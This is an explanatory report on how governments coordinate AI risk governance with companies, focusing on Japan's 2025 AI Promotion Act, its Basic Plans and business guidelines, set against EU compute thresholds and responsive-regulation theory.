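# How governments coordinate AI risk governance in cooperation with companies

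## What it means for a government to coordinate AI risk governance

AI risk governance is the set of laws, guidelines, tests and institutions that governments and companies use to try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The harms range from biased hiring by an AI tool to an attack on a power grid carried out with a model's help. Some governments govern AI risk mainly by coordinating. They publish non-binding guidance, collect information, test models with the developer's consent and align the work of their own ministries. They seldom give companies orders, and companies choose how to meet the goals.

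Japan is the clearest case because its AI Promotion Act of 2025 wrote the coordinating role into law without attaching penalties. In November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would add duties and penalties for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore have also relied on voluntary cooperation. South Korea and Australia planned legal duties, then delayed or dropped them.

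### From self-regulation to command

Lawyers divide the available instruments into hard law and soft law. Hard law consists of binding duties that a court or regulator can enforce through orders or penalties. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and principles that nobody can enforce directly but that still shape what people expect of a company. Hagemann argues in *From Soft Law to Soft Power* that soft law is flexible and builds a consensus on which later rules can rest. But it also leaves companies without long-term legal clarity, and agencies that use it face complaints that they have bypassed the normal rulemaking process. Hagemann works on AI policy at IBM, and an industry self-regulation centre helped fund the study.

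Governments combine the two kinds of law in different proportions. At one end of the scale, the state stays out, and companies write and police their own rules. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits, tied partly to pretraining loss (a measure of how well a raw model predicts text). Each developer would bind only itself, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival developer Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and discussing the measure's shortcomings.

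Under light-touch regulation, the government mostly guides companies, relying on existing law and voluntary action and adding few binding duties. Hagemann describes Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which gives companies practical advice that officials developed with industry. Companies are not legally required to follow it.

Under co-regulation, companies help write or apply rules that are backed by a statute. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, is voluntary. But developers of the most capable models that neither follow an approved code nor meet a European standard must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying with the EU's AI Act, according to the Act's text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

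The far end of the scale is command with penalties, which the same Act also uses. Developers must notify the Commission's AI Office of any model that poses "systemic risk". The Commission has had the power to fine developers that breach their obligations since 2 August 2026, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Commission's page. The Act therefore falls at two points on the scale, and few countries fit at only one.

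Writers use "co-regulation" loosely. Global Network Initiative's *"Soft" Governance in AI Development* applies it to Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which are non-binding. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, by the political scientists Héritier and Lehmkuhl, uses it for any rule-making by public and private actors together. The narrower sense, which requires a statute in the background, distinguishes the EU code from the Australian principles, and that difference matters to a company deciding whether it can refuse.

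The scale measures how much pressure the state applies. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) instead classifies countries by whether one law covers all AI ("horizontal", as in the EU) or each use has its own rules ("context-specific", as in the United Kingdom and Israel). Horizontal laws tend to be stricter, but context-specific rules can also be strict. For example, a medical regulator in a context-specific country can keep an AI device off the market.

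### Five tasks of a coordinating state

Governments that coordinate AI risk governance do five kinds of work. A country can do one well and neglect another, so comparing countries on each kind of work describes them better than giving each a single label.

- Setting norms with industry. Officials bring companies, researchers and civil society together to agree on good practice. Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, considers this one of the best roles for government and names the US standards agency NIST as a body that already does it. The result can be anything from a page of principles to a detailed procedure that an auditor could check.
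- Gathering and sharing information. Governments need to learn about capabilities, incidents and safety practices that developers see first. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* conceded that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. It offered figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic chose those measures itself. A government that depends on such offers learns what companies are willing to publish.
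- Testing models. A government can check a developer's claims by running its own tests, usually on terms that it negotiates with the developer.
- Aligning ministries and regulators. AI touches privacy, medicine, finance and defence at once, and separate agencies can easily issue conflicting advice or leave a gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, gave individual US agencies specific roles for this reason.
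- Stepping in when cooperation fails. This task calls for fallback powers, such as compulsory reporting, orders and fines. Coordinating governments differ most here, and some have almost none that are specific to AI.

AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate AI models, do much of the testing. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023. Park lists its three assigned jobs as evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research and helping others exchange information. The United States and Japan followed in early 2024. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Japan's is Japan AISI.

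### Why governments choose this approach

In a 2023 white paper that Park quotes, the British government promised to regulate the outcomes of AI in particular applications: "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." Governments that take this approach tend to give four reasons for it. Thierer, an advocate of the approach who writes for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes most of the case at length.

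Speed is the reason given most often for using guidance instead of statutes. Statutes change more slowly than the technology, which policy writers call the pacing problem. Thierer points to US agencies that had fallen behind on plans required by earlier AI laws, and to technology bills that failed in Congress despite wide support. Guidance is easier to revise. Singapore, for example, released its framework in 2019, updated it in 2020, and had published a draft version for generative AI by 2024.

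Governments also say that companies have the relevant knowledge. Héritier and Lehmkuhl give lack of expertise, along with lack of time, as a standard reason for governments to let others make rules. But the theory of delegation they use predicts that the more complex the technology, the less a government can control those it delegates to. A government that lacks expertise therefore has a reason to work with companies and also a reason to doubt what they report. It can resolve this problem only if it has some independent source of information, such as its own tests.

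Another concern in the debate is that strict rules will deter investment. Thierer argues that heavy regulation would weaken the United States against China. Park observes that the countries leading AI research, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, tend to prefer context-specific rules. This pattern is weak evidence that light rules attract investment. The United States led in AI before it had any AI-specific laws, and countries with large AI industries have more to lose from strict ones, so having a large industry may well lead a country to prefer light rules.

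Finally, existing laws already cover many harms. Thierer names consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts as the backstop when a developer's promises about safety or fairness turn out to be false. This argument is good for harms that have an identifiable victim and an existing regulator. For example, an employer that uses software to discriminate can break existing equality law. The argument is much weaker for a frontier model that could help thousands of people mount cyberattacks, because existing laws apply mostly after the damage is done and no single ministry is responsible for the problem. Thierer also acknowledges that some advance restrictions may become more necessary.

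### Compute thresholds and the pacing problem

Legislators have run into the pacing problem when deciding which models a frontier AI law should cover. Most have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to set the scope. Compute is a rough guide to capability, and a developer can estimate it before the model exists.

Two thresholds for training compute recur in AI rules, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, and the Commission can also designate a model itself, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The 10²⁶ threshold appears in US rules. Kumar and Manning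 (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite it from the AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule that the US government soon abandoned. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses it.

Both thresholds have quickly become outdated. The EU's lower threshold now covers models that are no longer exceptional. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The higher American threshold misses some exceptional models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶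 operations to train.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models above the threshold or raise it over time. Raising it would reduce the number of models covered but would not address capable models that need little compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, had argued for a more modest use of the threshold, in which it triggers closer scrutiny, such as model evaluations and risk assessments, and the results inform what safeguards the developer needs. They also wanted regulators to update the threshold and add other measures to it. All of this requires officials who can test models and get information from companies, so a state that chooses hard law still has to do much of what a coordinating state does.

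### Persuade first, escalate if ignored

The best-known theory of how to combine cooperation and compulsion predates modern AI. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) tried to settle a long dispute between people who thought companies obey only under threat of punishment and people who trusted persuasion. It argues that a regulator needs both, and should persuade first, punish if persuasion fails, and forgive once the company complies.

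Part of their argument comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled the regulator and the firm as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. The firm wants low costs and the regulator wants high compliance. A strategy called tit for tat often does well in such games. A player using it cooperates until the other side cheats, retaliates at once, and cooperates again as soon as the other side does.

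In their fieldwork, Braithwaite and colleagues interviewed executives and watched inspections in industries that included drug making, coal mining and nursing homes. They found that managers had mixed motives. Some agreed to costly improvements simply because the law required them, even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. At other times managers chased profit and took advantage of lenient inspectors. Pure persuasion therefore invites exploitation, while constant punishment insults people who are trying to behave well and teaches an industry to resist. Punishment also leaves regulators with less information, because staff told friendly inspectors about hazards but told tough enforcers little.

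Ayres and Braithwaite drew their enforcement pyramid from this. Persuasion forms the wide base, where the regulator does most of its work. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. Near the top it suspends the company's licence or shuts the plant, and at the peak it revokes the licence permanently.

The range of sanctions available to a regulator matters as much as the severity of the harshest one. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will rarely use it, and the station knows this. With a range of sanctions, the regulator can respond credibly to small breaches as well as grave ones. A firm can also often gain by delaying compliance and haggling over the terms, but it gains less if the penalty grows while it waits.

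A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. The lowest step is self-regulation. Next is "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies them, then enforces them if the firms do not. The top two steps are command with punishment at the regulator's discretion and command with automatic punishment. These steps are similar to the scale from self-regulation to command, but Ayres and Braithwaite treat them as a sequence for the state to follow. The state prefers the lowest step and announces in advance that it will move up if industry abuses the privilege. They thought that a visible capacity to impose harsh sanctions kept most business at the lowest step, and that both self-regulation and persuasion would be less likely to work if the state gave up those sanctions.

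For AI, the theory supports starting with persuasion if the state holds the upper steps, or can obtain them quickly, and notices when a company has stopped cooperating. The second condition may be harder to meet. A nursing home inspector can walk the corridors and talk to residents, but much of what matters at a frontier developer happens on internal systems that no official sees. A regulator cannot play tit for tat if it cannot tell whether a company has cheated. Outsiders can help it find out. Braithwaite's later summary, *Responsive regulation*, insists on a third party in the relationship, partly because companies may otherwise capture the regulator.

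### Legislation as a threat

The enforcement pyramid mostly concerns powers that a regulator already has. A related argument, about laws that do not yet exist, is that companies will do more voluntarily if they expect refusal to lead to legislation. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy, where hierarchy means binding decisions by legislatures and executive branches.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, turned the idea into an economic model of a regulator bargaining with a polluter. The core of it fits in one line. Let *L* be what a law would cost the firm, *p* the probability that the law passes if talks fail, and *V* the cost of a voluntary deal. A firm that cares only about expected cost will accept the deal when

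*V* ≤ *p* × *L*.

Suppose the law would cost the firm 100. The firm will accept a deal that costs up to 20 if it puts the chance of legislation at 20 per cent, and up to 80 if it puts the chance at 80 per cent. The regulator makes a similar calculation, and will settle for a weak deal if it doubts that the law would pass.

Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that leaves both sides better off, partly because voluntary action is more flexible and so cheaper. How much cleanup the agreement delivers depends on the threat of a law. A more likely law generally brings more, and a sufficiently likely one can bring the ideal amount, though the model does not guarantee it. With several firms, free riding can prevent an agreement altogether. The single-firm result suggests caution in interpreting AI pledges. Companies will sign something even under a weak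 threat, so the content of a pledge is better evidence of how seriously they took the prospect of a law than the fact that they signed, which is very weak evidence.

Officials can usually measure pollution, so both sides know what a deal requires and whether the firm has complied. An AI developer's promise to test "adequately" leaves far more room for argument on both points, and the model's equation does not account for promises that nobody can check.

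Scholars have not settled whether voluntary schemes work best under a strong threat of regulation. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, attributes this view to "some scholars" and warns that threats raise problems of their own. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* calls it a widespread assumption in the policy literature. Héritier and Eckert, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found that the threat of legislation prompted the European paper and PVC industries to regulate themselves. Once the industries had headed off the law, they carried out their promises under only weak government control, and they performed differently because their markets rewarded them differently. A government that rules out legislation in return for a pledge gives up its pressure just when the company has to start paying for what it promised.

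## Japan's AI Promotion Act and the role it gives the state

Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act gave the government no new power to punish companies. A year earlier, a group inside the ruling party had sketched a stricter law with inspections and criminal penalties. Two expert panels, the AI Strategic Council and the AI Institutional Study Group, gave the reasons for the lighter approach in their interim report of 4 February 2025, *中間とりまとめ* (2025).

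### Why the panels advised against penalties

Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both panels. The study group's fourteen members included the head of Japan AISI, several lawyers, a consumer adviser, and employees of Fujitsu, NEC and the telecoms company NTT. They heard fifteen witnesses, among them Google, Meta and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A four-week public consultation on the draft drew 4,557 comments, of which all but 340 came from individuals, according to the panels' secretariat in *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025).

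The panels' central rule was that the government should respect the autonomy of businesses and regulate by law only where it cannot expect them to deal with a risk voluntarily. They did not explain how officials would decide when that was the case. Where an existing law covered a field, they wanted ministries to use it first. They drew up a table that matched each risk of AI with the laws that apply. For instance, criminal law and defamation law cover deepfakes, and product liability law covers a self-driving car that malfunctions. For the risk that people might lose control of an AI as capable as a human in every area, they wrote "none" in the column for laws and made no specific proposal to fill the gap.

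The panels thought penalties would make a rule more likely to work, because a public body can use compulsion against a company that ignores it. But they also thought penalties may hold back the industry they apply to and make the law inflexible, since a rule that limits people's rights has to be clear and officials need time to settle what it covers. Officials can revise guidelines quickly and with less harm to innovation, but may then have to depend on companies' goodwill. The panels added that Japanese companies have a reputation for careful compliance, so a new rule might make them more hesitant than necessary about research and new products.

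A legal duty with no penalty attached is a third option, between penalties and guidelines. The panels claimed, without offering evidence, that merely writing a company's duties into a statute disciplines both domestic and foreign businesses and makes the rule effective to some extent. Their remark that Japanese companies comply carefully supports this a little, since a company that treats every rule with caution will probably take an unenforced duty seriously too. But the panels also observed that foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan, and that distance can make it hard to secure their cooperation. The claim is therefore weakest for foreign companies, which build most of the frontier models.

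The panels insisted that any system cover foreign providers on the same terms as domestic ones. People in Japan use foreign services every day, and an exemption would put Japanese companies at a disadvantage. The panels suggested that the rules name foreign businesses explicitly and that officials deal with a provider's Japanese branch or representative where it has one. In the Act that followed, the duty on businesses applies to "any person" who develops, provides or uses AI commercially. This is broad enough to include foreign companies, but it does not mention them or require them to appoint a representative in Japan.

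The panels wanted a statute, rather than guidelines alone, to give a central body clear authority over AI policy across ministries and to let the government ask companies for information, especially after a serious incident. They also cited public opinion. In a survey of 17,193 people in 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any country, and 77 per cent thought that AI needed regulation.

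The government used the same survey to justify its bill. The Cabinet Office's overview of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, compared the Japanese answers with those from three other countries.

| Country | Existing rules make AI safe to use | AI needs regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13% | 77% |
| United States | 30% | 67% |
| Germany | 39% | 65% |
| China | 74% | 56% |

The share of Japanese respondents who wanted new rules, 77 per cent, was in the middle of the range for the 17 countries. Japanese respondents therefore stood out more for distrusting their existing rules than for wanting new ones. The survey figures do not show whether they wanted penalties. The Cabinet Office also noted that only 9 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI, against 46 per cent in the United States. The government reasoned that people who feel safe with AI will use it more, so a law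 that reassures them also promotes the technology.

### The stricter plans of early 2024

A year before the interim report, volunteers in the AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had proposed something closer to the EU's approach. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024) outlined a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". Under this law, the government would designate certain developers of foundation models, which are large general models that other products run on, according to the models' size and purpose.

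Designated developers would have seven duties, adapted from promises American AI companies made to the White House in 2023. They would test their models in high-risk areas, using outside testers as well as their own staff, and share information about risks with the government and one another. They would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would also tell users when content came from AI, publish what their models could and could not do, and support research on AI's risks to society.

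Under this co-regulation approach, companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as Japan AISI. After a breach or an incident, officials could demand reports and inspect premises, and the government could impose surcharges or criminal penalties.

The drafters worried most that the Japanese government would lack information about foreign AI models. In one scenario they considered, an American model was involved in an accident. Its developer would deal first with American and European regulators, which could legally compel answers. The Japanese government, which could not, would learn less and learn it later. In the other scenario, the model came from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework of voluntary principles for advanced AI that Japan had launched as chair of the G7 in 2023. The Japanese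 government might then know nothing about the model's training data or security.

For a time the plan looked likely to become law. The Reuters article *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* relayed a newspaper report that the Liberal Democratic Party team would draft rules with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. But the party soon softened its position. In April 2024 its *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* put voluntary action first and supported only "the minimum necessary" hard law.

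In May 2024 the AI Strategy Team, a group of government officials, discussed legal duties for developers of large general-purpose models in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). Japan AISI and industry would work out the details, but the team left open whether Japan needed such a law. It also reported calls for the government to issue improvement orders and to name companies whose AI was likely to be abused. The team warned that officials might not understand opaque AI systems well enough to judge them independently, which could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It proposed gathering specialists in a body like Japan AISI, whether or not Japan regulated AI.

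By February 2025 the proposals no longer included designated developers, regular reports or inspections. The panels also doubted that model size was a good basis for regulation, since smaller models were becoming highly capable. They had reached that view before the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model.

In *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed the change to three developments. President Trump had won re-election and revoked the Biden administration's order on AI. European leaders had begun to worry that their AI Act would stifle innovation. The LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious laws hard to pass. These developments may well explain why the last duties for large developers disappeared,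 but the LDP had begun to soften its position before any of them. Three of the five people who drafted the February 2024 outline also sat on the panels that recommended the lighter law, so a change of experts does not explain the shift either.

### What the Act requires of companies

The cabinet sent its bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, 24 days after the interim report. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025, and the Act took full effect on 1 September. Leaving out penalties probably helped the bill move this quickly, because its drafters did not have to decide exactly whom the law covered. The Act defines AI broadly, as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement. Fukuoka (2025), in *AI新法を読み解く*, remarked that there was little practical point in arguing over the definition when nobody faced a penalty. By contrast, the EU and California had to set compute thresholds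 because their laws impose duties on particular models.

Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who served on the study group, compared the bill to what Japanese lawyers call a basic law, which sets out principles, plans and institutions for a whole field and leaves detailed rules to other statutes. He therefore rejected the complaint that an AI law without penalties would be ineffective. In his view, penalties belong in laws for particular sectors, such as those on medical devices or road vehicles, where legislators can balance the interests more precisely. He conceded that some of those laws had not caught up with AI. His argument is also weaker for frontier models, which no single sector's law covers.

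Only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies, as One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) pointed out. In the official English translation, the Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), businesses are "to endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and to create new industries, but they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Articles 6 and 8 require research institutes and citizens only to endeavor to cooperate.

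Many summaries miss this difference. Habuka, for example, described the duties on private actors as non-binding "duties to endeavor" in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. The Prime Minister's Office's one-page summary of the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, repeats the stronger wording for businesses. Fukuoka also noticed that wording but considered the duty largely a statement of principle, because it only asks for cooperation and carries no penalty. He and Habuka agree on the practical effect. A company that refuses to cooperate breaches a statutory duty, but the Act gives officials no way to punish it. Penalties under other laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, still apply.

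Article 7 also has little content of its own, because a company's duty to cooperate depends on the measures the government later adopts, chiefly guidelines and requests for information. The stronger wording lets officials cite a statute when they ask for documents, so a company's lawyers cannot describe the request as a mere courtesy. That may be enough to secure cooperation from a large Japanese company, but a foreign developer with no office in Japan has less reason to worry about its standing with Japanese ministries.

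### What the Act lets the government do

Most of the Act is about the government itself. Article 4 makes the national government responsible for designing and carrying out AI policy as a whole, and directs it to use AI in its own offices. Its coordinating role is most explicit in Article 9, which requires it to strengthen coordination among itself, local governments, research institutes and businesses. Under Article 13, it issues guidelines that follow international norms, and it adopted a set in December 2025.

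Article 16 covers much of what the LDP's drafters had wanted from compulsory reporting, but by softer means. It directs the government to do four things:

- collect information on how people develop and use AI, in Japan and abroad;
- analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights;
- consider countermeasures on the basis of that analysis;
- give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures".

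Fukuoka thought the government could use this article to publish the name of a company that behaved badly, which would be a real if modest sanction. But the article does not let the government demand documents, enter premises or order a company to change its product. The panels had also wanted officials to show restraint when making requests by following due process, protecting trade secrets and avoiding any arbitrary use of power that might discourage businesses.

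According to Habuka, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told the Diet in early 2025 that the government was preparing a law under which officials would first issue administrative guidance, then take stronger measures if guidance proved insufficient. Administrative guidance consists of non-binding recommendations, which Japanese agencies have long used to steer companies. The planned escalation resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but the Act itself provides only for guidance. To take stronger measures, the government has to find another law that covers the company's conduct.

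The Act's provisions for organising the state are more definite. Articles 19 to 24 create the AI Strategic Headquarters within the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. Under Article 18, the headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopts and the Prime Minister publishes.

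Article 25 lets the headquarters request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. The headquarters can also ask anyone else, including companies, for cooperation if it finds this "particularly necessary". The article attaches no consequence to refusing either kind of request, but a company can refuse more easily than a ministry, which can hardly ignore a body that the Prime Minister chairs.

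Of the five tasks of a coordinating state, the Act therefore does most for aligning ministries. It gives the government a legal basis for setting norms and gathering information, but no power to make companies follow the norms or provide the information. It does not mention Japan AISI or model testing, and it gives the government no fallback powers if a company refuses to cooperate. A supplementary provision requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and social change, and to take any measures the review shows to be necessary, but it sets no date for the review. Fukuoka contrasted this with Japan's personal data law, which the government reviews every three years.

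### Two Basic Plans in seven months

The cabinet adopted the first plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. The plan's aim is to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and most of its measures promote the use and development of AI. One of the plan's four sections of measures covers governance.

Each measure in the plan ends by naming the ministries responsible. When several share the work, a double circle usually marks the leader. For example, the Cabinet Office leads on studies of deepfakes under Article 16, and the National Police Agency leads on AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks. The economy ministry leads four other bodies in working out who should be liable when AI causes an accident. Marking a leader deals with a common failure of coordination, in which several agencies share a problem and each leaves it to the others.

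The plan also commits the government to a plan-do-check-act cycle, a routine from industrial quality control in which an organisation carries out a plan, checks the results and corrects the plan. The headquarters monitors progress, with support from a council of ministries and a panel of outside experts. In principle, the government revises the plan every year.

The first revision took less than seven months. The cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) on 14 July 2026, citing mainly the spread of agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Officials were now concerned about chains of malfunctions, unclear responsibility for what agents do, and cyberattacks in which an agent finds a weakness, plans the attack and revises it without human help. One measure on cyber defence names twelve ministries and agencies, led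 by the Cabinet Secretariat.

The second plan also calls for the headquarters to pool information from ministries, companies and international bodies about technical trends, incidents, developments abroad and methods of evaluating AI. The headquarters will then use this information to "encourage ministries and agencies to voluntarily inspect and review" their own AI rules, so it relies on persuasion even within the government. Pooling should still help, because a health ministry and a financial regulator that each see only a few incidents may miss a pattern. But the pool can contain only information that someone has reported, and the plan places no new duty on companies to report.

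The plans give some evidence that the cycle works when the government wants to change a rule. In December 2025 the government promised to prepare a bill easing consent requirements for personal data used in AI development. By July 2026 the bill had become law, with penalties for breaking the conditions of the exemption. This fits Fukuoka's view that Japan puts its penalties in laws on particular subjects. Here the Diet was willing to penalise misuse in a law that also made AI development easier.

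There is less evidence that the government can check how well it manages risk. In both plans, the government promises benchmarks but leaves the headquarters to set them, and neither plan gives a target for outcomes such as how soon officials learn of a serious incident. The clearest figure in either governance section is the first plan's pledge to roughly double the staff of Japan AISI, which measures the resources the government commits, not whether AI has become safer.

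### Agile governance

Habuka reads the Act as a plan-do-check-act cycle for the whole of society. The Basic Plan is the first step. Government, researchers, businesses and citizens then carry out their responsibilities under the Act. The government checks the results by gathering information and analysing cases under Article 16, and responds by changing laws, guidelines or the plan, or by advising companies. Habuka calls this agile governance. It addresses the pacing problem through continual revision of the rules, in which companies and others outside government take part. The government uses similar language. It made "agile response" one of the three principles in its first plan and promised "responsible agile governance" in its second.

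Habuka compares Japan's approach with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to follow set procedures, such as running a risk management system and keeping technical documents. EU authorities can act if a provider skips one. Japanese guidance recommends many of the same procedures, but ignoring them does not in itself break the law. This spares companies a good deal of paperwork, but it also means that Japanese authorities can usually take legal action only after a harmful outcome has violated an existing statute.

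Agile governance is most convincing for harms that are frequent and limited. Deepfakes produce many cases, so officials can study them, adjust their guidance and see whether matters improve. But the first cyberattack that shuts down a power grid may be a disaster. The second Basic Plan partly reflects this by calling for Japan AISI to evaluate frontier models in advance for threats to national security. These evaluations only work if developers provide enough access and information, and the Act lets developers decide how much to provide.

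Habuka suggests that when the government investigates advanced models, it could use the Hiroshima AI Process's reporting framework, under which developers describe their safety practices. This would make reports easier to compare, but the framework is also voluntary, so a reluctant company could still decline to submit one.

In his earlier paper, Habuka also pointed out that companies have an incentive not to cooperate, because those that disclose information may be criticised for it while those that refuse escape scrutiny. He advised the government to use the information to collect good practice and to limit who sees the sensitive parts. He also criticised the study group's closed discussions and called for a transparent process with more varied participants. His advice would make cooperation safer for willing companies but would do little to sway a company that prefers to say nothing. Under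 the 2025 Act the government could ask such a company again, perhaps name it publicly, or change the law. The second Basic Plan committed the government to "proactively and continuously review" its AI rules, including the Act, and four months later a government panel outlined an amendment with penalties.

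## What Japan asks of companies in practice

Companies have a duty to cooperate under Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act, and most of the detail about what this involves is in two sets of non-binding guidelines. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the first on 19 December 2025 to carry out Article 13. It is short and covers everyone from ministries to private citizens. The second, the AI Guidelines for Business, is a manual for companies. The internal affairs ministry and the economy ministry first published it in April 2024, before the Act existed, and issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026.

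### The December 2025 guidelines

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) lists ten elements to consider: human-centricity, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. It sets no single standard for appropriate AI. Each company decides how much to do about these elements, given its size and position, the risks of its AI and the technology available at the time.

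The headquarters singles out five matters for companies that develop or provide AI:

- Governance. Companies should manage risk from design to everyday use, and senior managers should take part in monitoring.
- Transparency. Companies should explain, within reason, where training data and outputs come from, and tell users about the system's limits and prohibited uses.
- Safety. They should assess how criminals could misuse the system, reduce false or biased output, and work on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content.
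- Continuity. They should plan in advance for system failures.
- Data owners. They should keep talking to the people whose data they use. Companies whose AI has a large social impact should also look for ways to share the benefits with those people.

A footnote extends all this to overseas businesses. The Act itself does not mention them, but according to One Asia Lawyers Group, the minister in charge told the Diet in April 2025 that the Act covers foreign companies doing business with people in Japan.

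The headquarters qualified many of its requests with phrases such as "within reasonable limits", so it is often hard to tell whether a company has complied. For instance, a copyright owner may ask what is in a model's training data, which the developer considers a trade secret. The developer is expected to consider the request sincerely and discuss it, but it could hold one meeting, refuse, and still claim to have complied.

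The government wrote these guidelines very quickly. The Cabinet Office gave the public seven days to comment, from 5 to 11 December, and the headquarters adopted the text eight days after the comment period closed. The panels that prepared the Act had allowed four weeks for comments.

### Developers, providers and business users

The AI Guidelines for Business are more specific because they divide companies by role. The two ministries summarise the expectations for each role in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026).

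| Role | What the company does | Main expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds AI systems, including by training models | Use training data lawfully, check for bias, prepare for unexpected conditions, keep records, and tell providers about risks and limits |
| Provider | Builds AI into a product or service for others | Stay within the developer's intended uses, check that customers' conditions match them, protect personal data, and tell customers about limits and faults |
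| Business user | Uses AI in its own work | Follow the provider's instructions, understand how accurate the output is, take care with personal and confidential data, and answer questions from people affected |

The guidelines do not cover consumers or people who supply data, although companies should still take care not to harm them. The ministries provide practical guidance in an appendix with checklists, worksheets and hypothetical cases, which they outline in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026).

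### What version 1.2 changed

Much of the new material concerns AI agents, defined as systems that sense their environment and act autonomously towards a goal, and "physical AI", such as self-driving vehicles and mobile robots. The ministries warn that these systems may do things nobody intended, give attackers more ways in and be harder to control. According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (Oh-Ebashi Newsletter, 2026), the main precautions companies should take are to build in points where a person decides and to apply "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. In their slides on the update, the ministries also advise business users to check regularly what an agent has done.

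The slides also warn auditors that a language model asked to justify a decision produces a plausible reason, which may not be how it reached the decision. A company that files these explanations as its audit trail therefore has little evidence of what happened inside the system.

Version 1.2 also clarifies the boundaries between roles. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) and then sells a system built on it is both a developer and a provider, so the expectations for developers about training data and bias apply to it too. Connecting a model to a database that it consults before answering is a provider's job.

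Guidelines can fall behind the technology even when officials update them every year. The ministries planned to mention "agentic AI", by which they mean several agents working together, mostly in a footnote and to cover it properly in a later year. Less than four months after version 1.2 of the guidelines came out, the cabinet gave the spread of agentic AI as its main reason for revising the Basic Plan.

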